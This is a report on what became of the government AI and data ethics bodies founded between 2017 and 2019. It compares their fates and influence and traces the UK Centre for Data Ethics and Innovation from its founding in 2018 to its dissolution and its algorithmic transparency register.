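# What happened to the first wave of government AI ethics bodies

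## What the bodies were and how their fate can be judged

Between 2017 and 2019, governments in Europe, North America and Asia set up public bodies to advise them on the ethics and governance of artificial intelligence (AI) and data. The best known were the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the European Union's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence and Germany's Data Ethics Commission. Denmark, France, Canada, Singapore and others also had councils or committees. Most were made up of experts from universities, business and civil society, supported by civil servants. Germany appointed 16 people and the EU appointed 52. These first-wave bodies wrote guidelines, opinions and recommendations, but could not compel companies or ministries to follow them.

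By December 2026 most of the early ethics bodies had gone or changed form. Some had delivered a report and disbanded as planned, ministries had taken over the work of others, and a few were still meeting. Governments began founding AI safety institutes in 2023, and some of these have already changed their names. The record of the ethics bodies is the nearest precedent for these institutes. How long a body lasted is not a reliable measure of its influence, because a body can last for years and change little, or disband after two years and leave its ideas in a law.

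### Why governments wanted them

The most direct reason for creating these bodies was that national AI strategies often included them. Governments were publishing these strategies to win research, investment and jobs from AI. The EU set out its strategy in April 2018. Two months later it appointed its 52 experts to support it, as the European Commission announced in *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018). The Government of Canada (2019) wanted its Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence to advise on building the country's strength in AI in a way that reflects Canadian values.

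In Sweden the economic purpose clearly came first. In the 2018 directive that founded its committee, *Samordnad och accelererad policyutveckling kopplad till den fjärde industriella revolutionens teknologier*, the government asked for proposals to remove rules that held back innovation in precision medicine, connected industry and automated vehicles. It mentioned ethics in passing, in a list with business models and the digital divide. The committee nevertheless took the name Committee for Technological Innovation and Ethics, or Komet. *Nationell inriktning för artificiell intelligens*, the government's national approach to AI, expresses worry about harm more plainly, giving skewed data, opacity and misuse as reasons to act early.

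The Cambridge Analytica scandal is a less certain cause. On 17 March 2018 newspapers in Britain and the United States reported that the political consultancy had obtained data from tens of millions of Facebook profiles, mostly without the users' knowledge. By then several governments had already decided to create such bodies. British ministers had committed themselves to a centre in 2017. The German governing parties had written a commission into the coalition agreement they signed on 12 March. The European Commission had opened its call for experts on 9 March, according to the register entry in EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The scandal more likely shaped what the bodies worked on. When the British government consulted on its centre that summer, respondents suggested data analytics in political campaigning as a priority, and one of the first two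 studies ministers commissioned dealt with the use of data to shape what people see online.

New data protection law also mattered indirectly. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, gave regulators strong powers over personal data but did not settle every question about decisions made by algorithms. In *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), its reply to the consultation, the UK government argued that existing law provided the foundations but that the state lacked a permanent capability to find the gaps. A few respondents disagreed, thinking existing legislation was enough.

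Governments also wanted to be seen as leaders. In the same reply, British ministers called their centre the first of its kind in the world and hoped it would help the country "lead the global debate" on the use of data. Lucilla Sioli, the responsible Commission official, wrote in *First workshop of the High-Level Expert Group on AI* that members wanted guidelines to reflect a distinctively European approach. Canada's Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence helped draft the founding declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum, according to the council's *Annual report 2019–20*.

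These motives sometimes conflicted. In the British consultation, companies complained of too much emphasis on ethics and too little on innovation, while charities and academics doubted that a centre with close links to industry could challenge unethical practice. Ministers replied that ethics and innovation supported each other. The disagreement affects how the bodies are judged, because a sponsor may count faster adoption of AI as a success, while a campaigner would look for whether a body had stopped a harmful use.

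### What kind of body, and on what footing

An adviser studies a question and makes recommendations, while a regulator applies the law to particular people and organisations. Denmark has both. In September 2026 its Data Ethics Council (Dataetisk Råd) published *Algoritmer kan forskelsbehandle* (2026), a non-binding explainer on how algorithms can treat groups of people differently. In November the Danish data protection authority (Datatilsynet) issued a decision binding on two influencers, *To influencere skal fjerne indhold med deres børn (influencer 1)* (2026). It found that they had shared pictures and videos of their children without a lawful basis and must take the material off their public profiles.

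The staff of a testing body examine AI models directly and report what the models can do and where they fail. The main example is the UK AI Safety Institute. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, which the Center for Data Innovation criticised in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025) as a missed chance to promote the use of AI. A testing body does not necessarily have a regulator's powers, and its findings may in practice serve as advice.

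Four features of a body's constitution come up repeatedly in what follows.

*Statutory footing* means that an act of the legislature establishes the body and its functions, so a minister alone cannot abolish it. France's national bioethics committee has this footing, but its digital ethics committee does not. The prime minister appoints members to the bioethics committee under the public health code, including an article from its legislative part, as in the French government's *Décret du 14 mai 2025 portant nomination au Comité consultatif national d’éthique* (2025). The digital ethics committee is based only on an earlier decree, cited in the French government's *Décret du 4 septembre 2025 portant nomination au Comité consultatif national d’éthique* (2025), which another prime minister can undo by decree.

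The *sponsor department* is the ministry that funds a body, staffs it or answers for it. Canada's council depends on Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) for nearly everything. Under ISED's *Terms of Reference of the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence*, the minister appoints the members and the co-chairs. The department acts as secretariat, may direct the council's work programme, drafts reports and must approve them before publication.

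A *fixed term* is an end date that a government sets when it creates a body. Sweden required Komet's final report by 31 December 2021. *Tilläggsdirektiv till Kommittén för teknologisk innovation och etik* (Swedish government, 2021) later gave Komet one more year.

A *duty to respond* obliges the government to answer recommendations within a set time. British ministers promised in a policy document to reply to their centre's substantive recommendations within six months, but no act of Parliament required them to.

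### Five fates, and where the bodies stand

A first-wave body could meet one of five fates, and some met two in turn.

- **Made permanent:** the government turns a pilot or temporary body into a standing one.
- **Renamed:** the body continues as a unit under another name, with or without a change of task.
- **Absorbed:** a larger department takes over the staff and tasks, and the unit ceases to exist.
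- **Expired on schedule:** the body ends on its set date, or on a later date after a formal extension.
- **Closed early:** the government ends the body before its date or, where it has no date, ends it without passing its work on. Had Berlin dissolved the Data Ethics Commission before its report, that would have been an early closure.

The boundaries between these categories are unclear. "Permanent" means only that a body has no set end date. An appointed council can stop meeting without any announcement, and then nobody can say exactly when it ended.

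| Body | Country | Founded | Legal basis at founding | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence | Austria | 2017 | Ministry appointment | No longer active |
| Data Ethics Commission | Germany | 2018 | Federal Government appointment after a coalition pledge | Expired on schedule, October 2019 |
| High-Level Expert Group on AI | EU | 2018 | Informal, temporary Commission expert group | Expired July 2020, after an extension |
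| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | UK | 2018 | Advisory committee of a department | Renamed February 2024; absorbed January 2025 |
| Office for AI | UK | 2018 | Joint unit of two departments | Absorbed; separate name dropped in 2024 |
| Committee for Technological Innovation and Ethics | Sweden | 2018 | Government directive | Expired December 2022, after an extension |
| Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data | Singapore | 2018 | Government appointment | Unclear |
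| National Security Commission on AI | United States | 2018 | Act of Congress | Expired October 2021 |
| Automated Decision Systems Task Force | United States (New York City) | 2018 | City law | Expired after its report of November 2019 |
| Advisory Council on AI | Canada | 2019 | Ministerial appointment | Active |
| Data Ethics Council | Denmark | 2019 | Government decision | Active |
| National Pilot Committee for Digital Ethics | France | 2019 | Prime minister's initiative | Made permanent by decree, May 2024; active under a new name |

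The Office for AI is a borderline case because it was a policy unit that promoted the uptake of AI, with an advisory council attached. Ministers dropped its separate branding on the day they renamed the ethics centre, as UKAuthority reported. The centre's staff went to three parts of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's farewell post, *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025). Work that is absorbed this way depends on the survival of the department that takes it in, and in 2026 the government began to close the whole department, as Biometric Update reported in *UK gov’t proceeding with GOV.UK and private sector digital ID plans*.

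Only the two American bodies were created by law, and both were temporary. A statute protects a body from being closed by a minister, but the legislature can set an end date in the same statute.

According to CCNE du Numérique's *Création du C.C.N.E. du Numérique* (2024), France created a permanent successor to its pilot committee in May 2024. The prime minister named its twenty members only in September 2025 (CCNEN, *Le Comité consultatif national d’éthique du numérique annonce la nomination*, 2025), so the permanent body existed largely on paper for more than fifteen months. It has since worked normally, and in April 2026 it issued a joint opinion with the bioethics committee on brain–machine interfaces (CCNE and CCNEN, *Interfaces cerveau-machine et autres neurotechnologies numériques*, 2026).

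### Durability

Durability has three parts, namely whether a body keeps its existence, its mandate and its independence. They can come apart.

The British centre lost its independence before it ceased to exist, and its work continued without the outside board that had once directed it. Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025) records a minister telling Parliament that the 2024 change of name had not altered the remit. But Parallel Parliament's *Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2024) records that, within weeks of the change, another minister described the unit as a directorate of the department and referred to its "former board members".

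Canada's council still exists, but it now has rivals for its advisory role. The minister renewed its membership in March 2025, as the National Law Review (2025) reported, and launched a separate advisory group on AI risks the same day. That September the government gave a temporary task force the job of advising on a new national AI strategy. In October 2026 the prime minister launched a National Council on Artificial Intelligence. ISED says the new council builds on the older one without replacing it. That may be so, but the government now has several bodies to consult for the advice it once sought from one.

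### Influence, and what counts as evidence of it

Influence means a change in law, policy or official practice that resulted from a body's work and that an outsider can trace. Tracing it requires a dated recommendation, specific enough to recognise later, and an official act that contains it. The two must also be connected by a citation in the explanatory papers, an account by the people who drafted the act, or unusual wording that appears in both. Even then, the government may already have been moving towards the change, or may have heard the same proposal from somebody else.

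Much of what bodies and their sponsors offer as proof falls short of this. In *Teknikutveckling och förvaltning* (2022), Komet's chair, Jon Simonsson, reported more than 70 publications and about thirty policy submissions, but these figures measure effort rather than influence. He also reported that several ministries had acted quickly on Komet's ideas. That claim is about influence, but it comes from someone with a stake in it and needs a list of the decisions to support it. The same applies to the claim in the Canadian Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence's *Annual report 2020–21* that the council's advice played a "critical role" in renewing the country's AI strategy. Agreement between advice and policy also proves less in Canada than it would elsewhere, because a department that can direct the council's work and must approve its reports will tend to receive advice close to its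 own plans.

A sponsor's acknowledgement is stronger evidence of influence when it names particular documents, because readers can check the claim against them. The European Commission calls its expert group's work central to its approach to AI, and lists a white paper and other policy documents that drew on the recommendations. It also credits the group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI with guiding the legislation then in preparation. Ministerial approval is weaker evidence, because it leads to influence only if authorities then do something differently. In 2025, for example, Denmark's digital minister broadly backed the Data Ethics Council's recommendations on generative AI in public authorities in an answer to parliament (Digitaliseringsministeriet, 2025).

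The hardest evidence to weigh is a resemblance between a body's advice and a later law. According to the Science Media Center's summary, *Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission*, Germany's Data Ethics Commission proposed in 2019 to sort algorithmic systems into five levels of risk, to ban some or all uses at the highest level, and to adopt an EU regulation on such systems. The EU's AI Act of 2024 is a regulation that bans some practices and grades others by risk. Its timing and content are consistent with German influence, but the European Commission's expert group was advising on the same questions at the same time, and only the drafting history can show how much came from the German commission.

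Use by others is a firmer sign, especially when a body has produced an instrument (a standard, framework, test or register). Observers can count the authorities that fill in a register or the companies that apply a test, and these may keep using the instrument after the body that designed it is gone. A government's duty to respond also helps, because a dated reply records which recommendations it accepted and which it refused.

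The account should also include requests that governments refused. In spring 2025 the Danish council asked the government to assess the ethical consequences of a bill on the powers of the police intelligence service. The government did not, and the bill went to parliament on a fast track, as the council complained in a letter to members of parliament (Dataetisk Råd, 2025). The council then did the assessment itself and sent it to parliament in June. A council without a secure position could hardly have done this, but the government had still not acted on the council's request.

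## The UK Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2017–2025

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation existed under two names from November 2018 to January 2025. Ministers founded it as an independent adviser and said Parliament would later establish it by law. In September 2021 they dropped the plan to legislate and made delivering their own policy the centre's main task. Its outside board closed two years later. The department that employed the staff then renamed the unit and later broke it up.

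### The promise of a statute

The chancellor, Philip Hammond, announced the centre in the Budget of November 2017. *Building the new economy*, one of the UK government's Budget documents, described it as a "world-first advisory body" for safe and ethical innovation. Ministers also had a commercial purpose for it. According to the Budget passage reproduced at the time by CSER, a Cambridge research centre on catastrophic risks, it would help to "lay the foundations for AI adoption". The centre's second name also included the word "adoption", so the later change of direction had some basis in the original plan.

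The Royal Statistical Society and the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee called for a national body on data governance or ethics in 2016, and the British Academy and the Royal Society jointly did the same in 2017. That year's Conservative manifesto also contained a commitment on data ethics.

The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), which sponsored the centre, opened a consultation in June 2018. In the *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Consultation* (2018), ministers called a statutory footing "critical" to the centre's long-term capacity, independence and authority. They proposed to start without one because legislation would take time, they wanted advice soon, and a trial period would show which legal powers the centre needed. These might include a power to request information from businesses, regulators and government departments, which could have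 let the centre examine algorithms whose owners were unwilling to discuss them.

More than 100 responses came in. Most respondents supported a statute, and most of those thought Parliament should legislate only after the trial. A smaller number feared that another statutory body would confuse a field already full of regulators.

In its reply of 20 November 2018, the UK government kept the plan for a statute and strengthened two procedures. The consultation paper had proposed that the government publish one response a year to the centre's recommendations. Ministers replaced this with a six-month deadline for responding. They also promised that the secretary of state would lay an annual report from the centre before Parliament.

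The promises had weak points from the start. Ministers set no date for the statute and made it subject to official approvals and space in the legislative programme. The draft terms of reference asked the centre to report regularly to Parliament on whether the rules for AI and data were adequate. Ministers left this out of the final version, so the centre's formal route to Parliament was through the minister.

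### An adviser inside its own department

Until Parliament legislated, the centre was an advisory committee of DCMS, and the department's civil servants did its work. The chair had to agree the centre's annual work programme with the secretary of state and answered to them for its performance.

On 21 November 2018, members of the House of Lords asked how the centre could be independent. Lord Ashton of Hyde, answering for the UK government, said that the secretary of state would agree the work plan but that "what the centre says will not be up to him". He added that, as far as he knew, the centre had no specific power to demand information, and that ministers could consider this when they worked on the statute.

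Lord Ashton's distinction between choosing subjects and dictating findings is real, and many advisory bodies work this way. But a minister who agrees the subjects can still keep an adviser away from awkward ones. There is little sign that this happened at the beginning. The first two subjects, online targeting and bias in algorithmic decisions, were both contentious, and the second included the use of algorithms by the police and local councils.

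The centre's early independence depended mostly on its board. The first chair, Roger Taylor, had founded the healthcare data company Dr Foster. The members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the fertility specialist Lord Winston, the bishop of Oxford and Dame Patricia Hodgson, a former chair of the communications regulator Ofcom. They had reputations of their own and could disagree with a minister at little personal risk. The government expected them to work two to three days a month. The centre had £9 million for its first three years, but neither the money nor the board's standing prevented a later minister from changing it.

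Ministers publicly launched the centre at 11 Downing Street in March 2019. Taylor (2021) recalled in *Reflections from Roger Taylor* that the centre's brief was to make the UK a world leader in the safe and responsible adoption of AI.

Taylor was still arguing for a statute in February 2020, a year after the launch. Policy Connect reported that he stressed its importance to a cross-party group of parliamentarians interested in data. The Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethical standards, endorsed the plan in a report the same year. The committee wanted the centre to look for gaps in regulation and advise regulators and ministers on them. It also asked the government to clarify the centre's overall purpose before legislating, which suggests that informed outsiders still found the purpose unclear more than a year after the founding.

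### Late replies

The government missed its six-month deadline for replying to each of the centre's first two large reviews. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *CDEI review of online targeting*, published in February 2020, restated the commitment, so a reply was due that August. It came in July 2021, almost eleven months late, as an appendix to *Letter to CDEI Chair Roger Taylor* (Dowden, 2021), in which Oliver Dowden, then secretary of state at DCMS, thanked Taylor for his service. Dowden also used the letter to answer the centre's review of algorithmic bias, which had appeared at the end of 2020, so that reply was weeks late.

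The pandemic caused some of the delay. Other bodies also had to wait, and in May 2021 a DCMS minister thanked the standards committee for its patience in waiting for a reply to its 2020 report.

Both of the government's replies were appendices titled "update", and they consist largely of lists of consultations, strategies and draft laws on the same subjects as the centre's work. Some of the answers in them are definite. In the UK government's *Update on online targeting* (2021), ministers accepted the centre's recommendation that Ofcom's codes of practice should deal with whole systems, but said there would not necessarily be a separate code on targeting. Other answers are less clear. The centre had proposed that public bodies be legally required to disclose algorithms that significantly affect decisions about individuals. Dowden neither accepted nor refused this, and instead described plans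 to pilot transparency measures.

Ministers and the centre also worked together on how the replies would appear. At a 2021 meeting, the board welcomed a "positive draft response" from the government, according to the centre's minutes, and staff planned to publish a review of the centre's first two years alongside the response. Sharing the draft may have been only a courtesy, but it also gave the board a chance to object to vague answers before publication.

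The government had set the six-month deadline itself, and when it passed nobody had the power to enforce it.

### September 2021

The government had begun to reconsider the centre's role in late 2020, when it consulted on a National Data Strategy. It proposed that the centre should monitor AI, work in partnership with other organisations and test practical interventions. It also asked whether a statute would help.

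For some months ministers said little about the centre's future. DCMS's *Government Response to the Committee on Standards in Public Life's 2020 Report* (2021), dated 19 May, said that officials would advise on it in April 2021, although that month had already passed, and referred to building on the centre's "existing independent status". Also in May, Computer Weekly reported that the government said it was recruiting a new chair and a refreshed board. Taylor left at the end of June.

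On 10 September 2021, John Whittingdale, the minister for media and data, told Parliament in a written statement that the government had no plans to put the centre on a statutory footing "at this time". The government would give the centre "the primary role of operationalising government's data and AI policy", and Whittingdale said its status as an expert committee was adequate for that work. The centre would no longer have to report to Parliament separately from DCMS, and members of Parliament could scrutinise it as they would any other part of the department.

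Whittingdale based the decision on an internal review and on responses to the data strategy consultation. The government had said in 2018 that it would use the trial period to test the centre's functions, so the decision was less abrupt than it may look. The new role also calls for less independence, since a team that carries out a department's policy has to work closely with that department.

There was also a reasonable argument for the new role. Officials who help a council or ministry build a system can affect how it works, while a report can go unanswered, as the one on targeting did for seventeen months. The centre was already running pilots in local government, transport, recruitment and social care. Even Taylor, who had wanted the statute, wrote as he left that the centre's work with partners had been just as important as its policy reports.

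The statement's reasoning is weak because Whittingdale gave the centre a new job and then observed that the new job did not require a statute. Ministers had wanted the statute for the original job, which included telling them where their own rules fell short, and the statement did not explain who would now do that. DCMS's May reply to the standards committee partly answered this by pointing to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of regulators, as a way to find regulatory gaps. The forum's members had legal powers that the centre lacked, but they could not easily replace a body with a mandate to comment on government as a whole, including the government's own use of algorithms.

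The board's position changed along with the centre's. Under the June 2018 plan, staff were to report directly to the board. The 2021–23 terms of reference, which the secretary of state approved, gave the new board the task of supporting the centre's objectives (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2021). A minister later described the arrangement to Parliament similarly, as a team of civil servants supported by an expert advisory board (Parallel Parliament).

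The new board first met on 27 October 2021, with twelve members present (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2021). Edwina Dunn, a member of the original board, was to serve as interim chair while ministers looked for a permanent one. She left in January 2023, and the Cambridge professor Neil Lawrence succeeded her, also as interim chair. Ministers had promised in 2018 to help the centre develop its own identity and voice, but Dunn (2023), in *Reflections from the CDEI Advisory Board*, wrote approvingly of its path from early policy reviews to its position as "a key part of DCMS".

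### The AI Council

The centre was one of three AI bodies the government was setting up in 2018. The AI Council brought together senior figures from industry and universities to promote the sector's growth. The Office for AI, a joint unit of DCMS and the business department, coordinated policy and acted as the council's secretariat. Lord Ashton told the Lords that the council would focus more on carrying out the government's agreement with the AI industry than on ethics.

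The council began work in 2019 and published its recommendations, the *AI Roadmap*, in January 2021. The government said it was basing its National AI Strategy partly on these recommendations. The council had influence by that measure, although ministers had asked for the roadmap and were planning a strategy that would need one.

In early 2023 the government created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which took over responsibility for AI. By then ChatGPT had brought large language models, which produce text in response to a prompt, to the attention of prime ministers. That June, former Labour prime minister Tony Blair and former Conservative leader William Hague published a joint report on how the state should respond.

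Blair and Hague (2023) argued in *A New National Purpose* that the existing sources of advice had failed. They wrote that none had noticed the importance of the transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models, or of the models themselves, until ChatGPT made headlines. In their view, the relevant expertise now lay mostly in a few companies rather than in the country's established institutions. They recommended that the government dissolve the AI Council and seek more advice from leading technology firms.

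This serious criticism applies to the ethics centre as well as the council, because the first function in the centre's terms of reference was to anticipate risks and opportunities. An adviser with that task should have seen language models coming. But the failure was widespread. Blair and Hague made the same complaint about the recent AI strategies of the government, the University of Cambridge and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. Their remedy also had a drawback, because a government that relies on AI companies for advice is consulting firms about rules that will bind them. Blair and Hague recognised this and wanted more public research partly so that the state would have experts without such conflicts of interest.

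On 7 July 2023, less than four weeks after Blair and Hague's report, the government ended the AI Council. According to DSIT's *AI Council* (2023), members' fixed terms of up to three years were coming to an end. The department would set up a wider group of expert advisers, alongside a new taskforce on advanced AI models. The government had already announced in March that it would review the council's role, so the report may have hastened a decision that was already coming.

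### The last board meeting

The centre's own board met for the last time on 5 September 2023. The minutes, published by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2023), show how far the new interest in AI safety had begun to draw on its staff. Other parts of government had asked the centre for help with five pieces of work:

- leading the government's response to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models;
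- designing and running the Manchester Prize, worth £1 million a year for ten years;
- supporting the AI Safety Summit, which Britain was to host that November;
- advising on AI skills;
- helping with the response to a review of the country's computing capacity.

The minutes group all five under AI safety, although the prize, the skills work and the computing review were at least as much about building up the industry. They don't include the number of staff involved. The centre's regular projects continued, and the team reported progress on its transparency standard for public bodies and a competition to reduce bias in AI systems.

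Board members worried about staffing for the transparency work during what was described in the minutes as the "AI Summit and Taskforce surge". They also found the word "safety" ambiguous. Staff explained that, for the summit and the taskforce, it referred to long-term risks from the most advanced AI. The centre had mostly dealt with systems already in use, such as tools for recruitment or policing, which fell largely outside that definition.

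Whittingdale, who had announced the 2021 changes and was a minister again, joined the last part of the meeting, four days before the board closed. The members told him they were concerned about how the department would keep supporting the centre's work "amidst competing priorities on AI". He thanked them for their feedback and said the department would like to keep drawing on their expertise.

The government did not publicly announce the closure. The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* drew wider attention to it later that month. Lawrence told the reporter that he had "strong suspicions" about the decision and that nobody had discussed it with him beforehand. Another member, who spoke anonymously, had expected the board to continue and learned at short notice, around August, that it would not.

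The word "sacks" in the headline goes too far, since the terms of reference covered 2021 to 2023 and the minutes of the last meeting also mention the members' terms ending. In *Championing responsible innovation* (2023), the Centre's staff thanked the members and said they would now seek outside advice "in an agile way". The department told The Record that it was drawing on a broader group of experts without a formal board.

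These eight board members left in September 2023 because their terms had expired. Ministers could have reappointed them or recruited others, as they had done in 2021, but chose to do neither. Board members had been appointed through the standard public appointments process, met regularly and published minutes. With the pool of experts that replaced the board, officials decide whom to ask and about what, and an expert who has not been asked has no occasion to object. A pool may well give better technical advice on a particular project, but it is less likely to tell a minister that the department has its priorities wrong, as the board had just done.

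A former senior official of the centre gave The Record an explanation that relies less on deliberate choice. The official said that by the time the centre was under its fourth prime minister and seventh secretary of state, government was no longer sure what it was for, and ministers "weren't invested". When the centre was founded, staff had assumed that it would be given a statutory footing or moved outside the department. This is a single anonymous account from someone with reason to be disappointed, but it fits the documents, which show each new set of ministers expecting a little less independence from the centre and nobody setting out to abolish it.

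Marion Oswald, a departing board member, wrote in the centre's farewell post that she looked forward to it keeping a "distinct identity" despite losing its board. The centre changed its name less than five months later.

### A new name, then no unit

On 6 February 2024 the government published its plans for AI regulation. In the accompanying statement (Hansard, *Written Statements*, 2024), Michelle Donelan, the secretary of state, announced that the centre would become the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. She said the new name reflected its mission more accurately.

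DSIT's *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2024), a notice of three short paragraphs, described the unit as a directorate that developed tools to help organisations adopt AI responsibly, in support of the department's broader mission. The description was fair, because the centre had been doing this kind of work since 2021. A minister could therefore say, and did, that the remit had not changed. The new name dropped the word "ethics" and removed the last public sign of a body separate from the department.

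In the same statement, Donelan announced the end of the Office for AI as a separate brand. She said that AI had become central to the work of the whole department and that the office's policy staff now belonged to a new AI policy directorate. Eight months earlier, Blair and Hague had recommended nearly the opposite. They wanted a stronger Office for AI, with specialists in fields from law to ethics, that would run planning exercises with every department and consult a panel of outside experts. Ministers followed their advice on the AI Council but not on the Office for AI, where they treated AI's broad importance as a reason to stop having a separate office.

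The Labour government elected in July 2024 closed the ethics unit by the same logic. In January 2025 it enlarged the Government Digital Service, which builds and oversees digital services across the state, and set up an AI Opportunities Unit. On 22 January the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit announced that its work would go to three teams. The Government Digital Service took the work on responsible use in the public sector, algorithmic transparency and technologies that protect privacy. The AI Opportunities Unit took the Manchester Prize and the work on AI assurance, ways to check and show that a system can be trusted. The staff who studied public attitudes joined the department's Digital Inclusion team.

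There was a practical case for each move. The Government Digital Service already had a data ethics team, inherited from another office, and it made sense for people who wrote guidance for the same public bodies to work in the same organisation. The department said it wanted specialists close to the teams driving the adoption of AI. An ethics specialist in such a team can raise a problem while a project can still change, but also works for managers whose success depends on adoption. After January 2025, the specialists had no common head of unit or board. The farewell post promised that the Government Digital Service would set up a Responsible AI Advisory Panel, which would restore some outside advice in one of the three places where staff now worked.

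In October 2025 Ian Murray, a minister at DSIT, answered two parliamentary questions about what had become of the unit and its staff. On 20 October he repeated the account from January, including the transfer of the public sector work to the Government Digital Service (Parallel Parliament, *Innovation*, 2025). On 21 October he said that there was "no direct equivalence" between the unit's functions and those of the Government Digital Service, and that the department had disbanded the unit as a distinct directorate and integrated its functions into "other DSIT policy teams" (also on Parallel Parliament).

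The two answers are hard to reconcile. Murray may have meant that the work had merged with other work after the transfer, so that no team now matched the old one. That would be a normal result of absorption, but a reader would not infer it from the statement that the functions had gone to other policy teams.

The second question also covered staff numbers before and after the changes. Murray said the unit had about 32.9 full-time equivalent staff in March 2024, at the end of the financial year. He gave no number for the year before, because the centre had still belonged to DCMS, and none for the officials who had taken over its functions. Parliament therefore cannot tell from these answers whether more or fewer people do the work today.

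## What the UK centre left behind

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's most visible product is a public register of algorithms used by British public bodies. The register held 125 records in April 2026, and central government departments must now contribute to it. The centre also helped start an industry that checks AI systems, and some advice in its two 2020 reviews resembles later law. The centre made its best-known recommendation while it was independent, but the government acted on it mostly after September 2021, when ministers gave up the plan for a statute.

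### What a transparency record contains

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template that a public body fills in for each relevant tool. A tool is relevant if it significantly influences decisions that affect the public or if it deals with the public directly, according to the UK government's guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023). A chatbot on a council's website counts. Software that converts handwriting to text does not count when archivists use it on old documents, but it may count when a department uses it to read application forms, because it could misread some people's handwriting and harm their chances.

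Each record has two tiers. Tier 1 is for the general reader and explains in a few sentences what the tool does and why the body uses it. The guidance gives the example of an invented tool that a council introduced to save labour and reduce errors when allocating places at oversubscribed secondary schools. Tier 2 is for journalists, charities and specialists, and covers the team and senior post responsible for the tool, any outside supplier, the technical design, the data, the degree of human oversight and the risks.

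A named official in each department identifies the tools in use. The team behind each tool then completes the template, which usually takes three to five hours once it has the information. Lawyers, press officers and senior managers may have to approve the draft before it goes to a central team for publication. Departments can withhold details that would help fraudsters or hackers, or harm a supplier's commercial interests. The government based these exemptions on freedom of information law and prefers an incomplete record to none.

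The procedure depends on departments finding and declaring their own tools. If a tool is missing from the register, a reader cannot tell whether it is exempt, out of scope or forgotten.

The requirement to publish covers all government departments. It also covers arm's-length bodies, which work at some distance from ministers, if they provide frontline services or deal directly with the public, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). English councils do not have to take part, and Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland make their own policy, as the Open Government Partnership's *Promoting Government Transparency of Algorithmic Tools in the United Kingdom* explains. Some bodies outside the requirement publish voluntarily, and the UK government's register, *Algorithmic transparency records*, lists nine English councils and a few police forces among its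 37 organisations.

### From six records to 125

The UK government launched the standard as a voluntary pilot on 29 November 2021, although it cited the bias review's call for compulsory disclosure. The centre had worked on the design with the Central Digital and Data Office, a new unit of the Cabinet Office. Their research with members of the public suggested that few people would look up records themselves, but that the public wanted specialists to be able to scrutinise the tools for them.

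The 2022 pilots led to six published records, according to OECD OPSI, an international observatory of public sector innovation. In September 2023, when ministers closed the centre's advisory board, a departing member told The Record that central government had not widely adopted the standard. The member was also "surprised and disappointed" that the government had not promoted it in its AI white paper that March. In Computer Weekly's *UK government quietly disbands data ethics advisory board*, the same member complained that there was very little political will to get public bodies to adopt the centre's work.

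The figures supported the complaint. In March 2024 the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, reported that only eight of 32 organisations in its survey said they always or usually complied with the standard. Computer Weekly noted that the register then held seven records. Some of the eight may have had no tools to declare, but the register was still nearly empty more than two years after the launch.

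By then ministers had changed the rule so that all departments would have to use the standard. They announced the change in February 2024, in the same package of AI plans that gave the centre its new name. UKAuthority's *Whitehall departments to conform to algorithm transparency standard* reported that ministers also planned to extend the requirement across the public sector over time. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2024) set out the preparations, including a searchable register and nine-week groups in which teams from different bodies would write their records in parallel.

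The announcement had little effect at first. The law firm Burges Salmon, in *How is AI being used in UK government?*, counted only two more records in 2024 before the Guardian reported on the problem that November. Peter Kyle, then the secretary of state, admitted to the newspaper that the public sector "hasn't taken seriously enough" the need to be open about its algorithms. The department published 14 records on 17 December, according to a minister's letter (DSIT, *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill*, 2025).

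Parliament was still dissatisfied in March 2025, when the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine public spending, published *Use of AI in Government*. The committee found just 33 records and said too few departments were reporting openly, according to The Stack's *UK gov's AI ambitions at odds with creaking legacy kit*. It concluded that slow progress on transparency and standards was jeopardising public trust, and asked the department to write within six months about compliance, as Burges Salmon noted.

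The count rose faster after that. The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) gave a total of 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous 12 months. Elena Hess-Rheingans, the official responsible for getting departments to use the standard, told the Open Government Partnership that agreement in a meeting did not mean teams would submit their records immediately. Her team had worked in phases, starting with departments and moving on to arm's-length bodies.

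Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025) also contains an answer from that November in which the minister Ian Murray put the total number of records on the register at "over 36", well below the figure his officials had published in May. The May post had mentioned 36 recent records, 26 from central government and 10 from councils and devolved administrations, so the answer may have given that number instead of the total.

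*Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, gives the latest total as 125. It also reports that by the end of 2025 the government had met its target of publishing records for every relevant tool that departments had identified by that March. The board member's complaint about central government is therefore out of date, although it was accurate for more than a year after the member made it.

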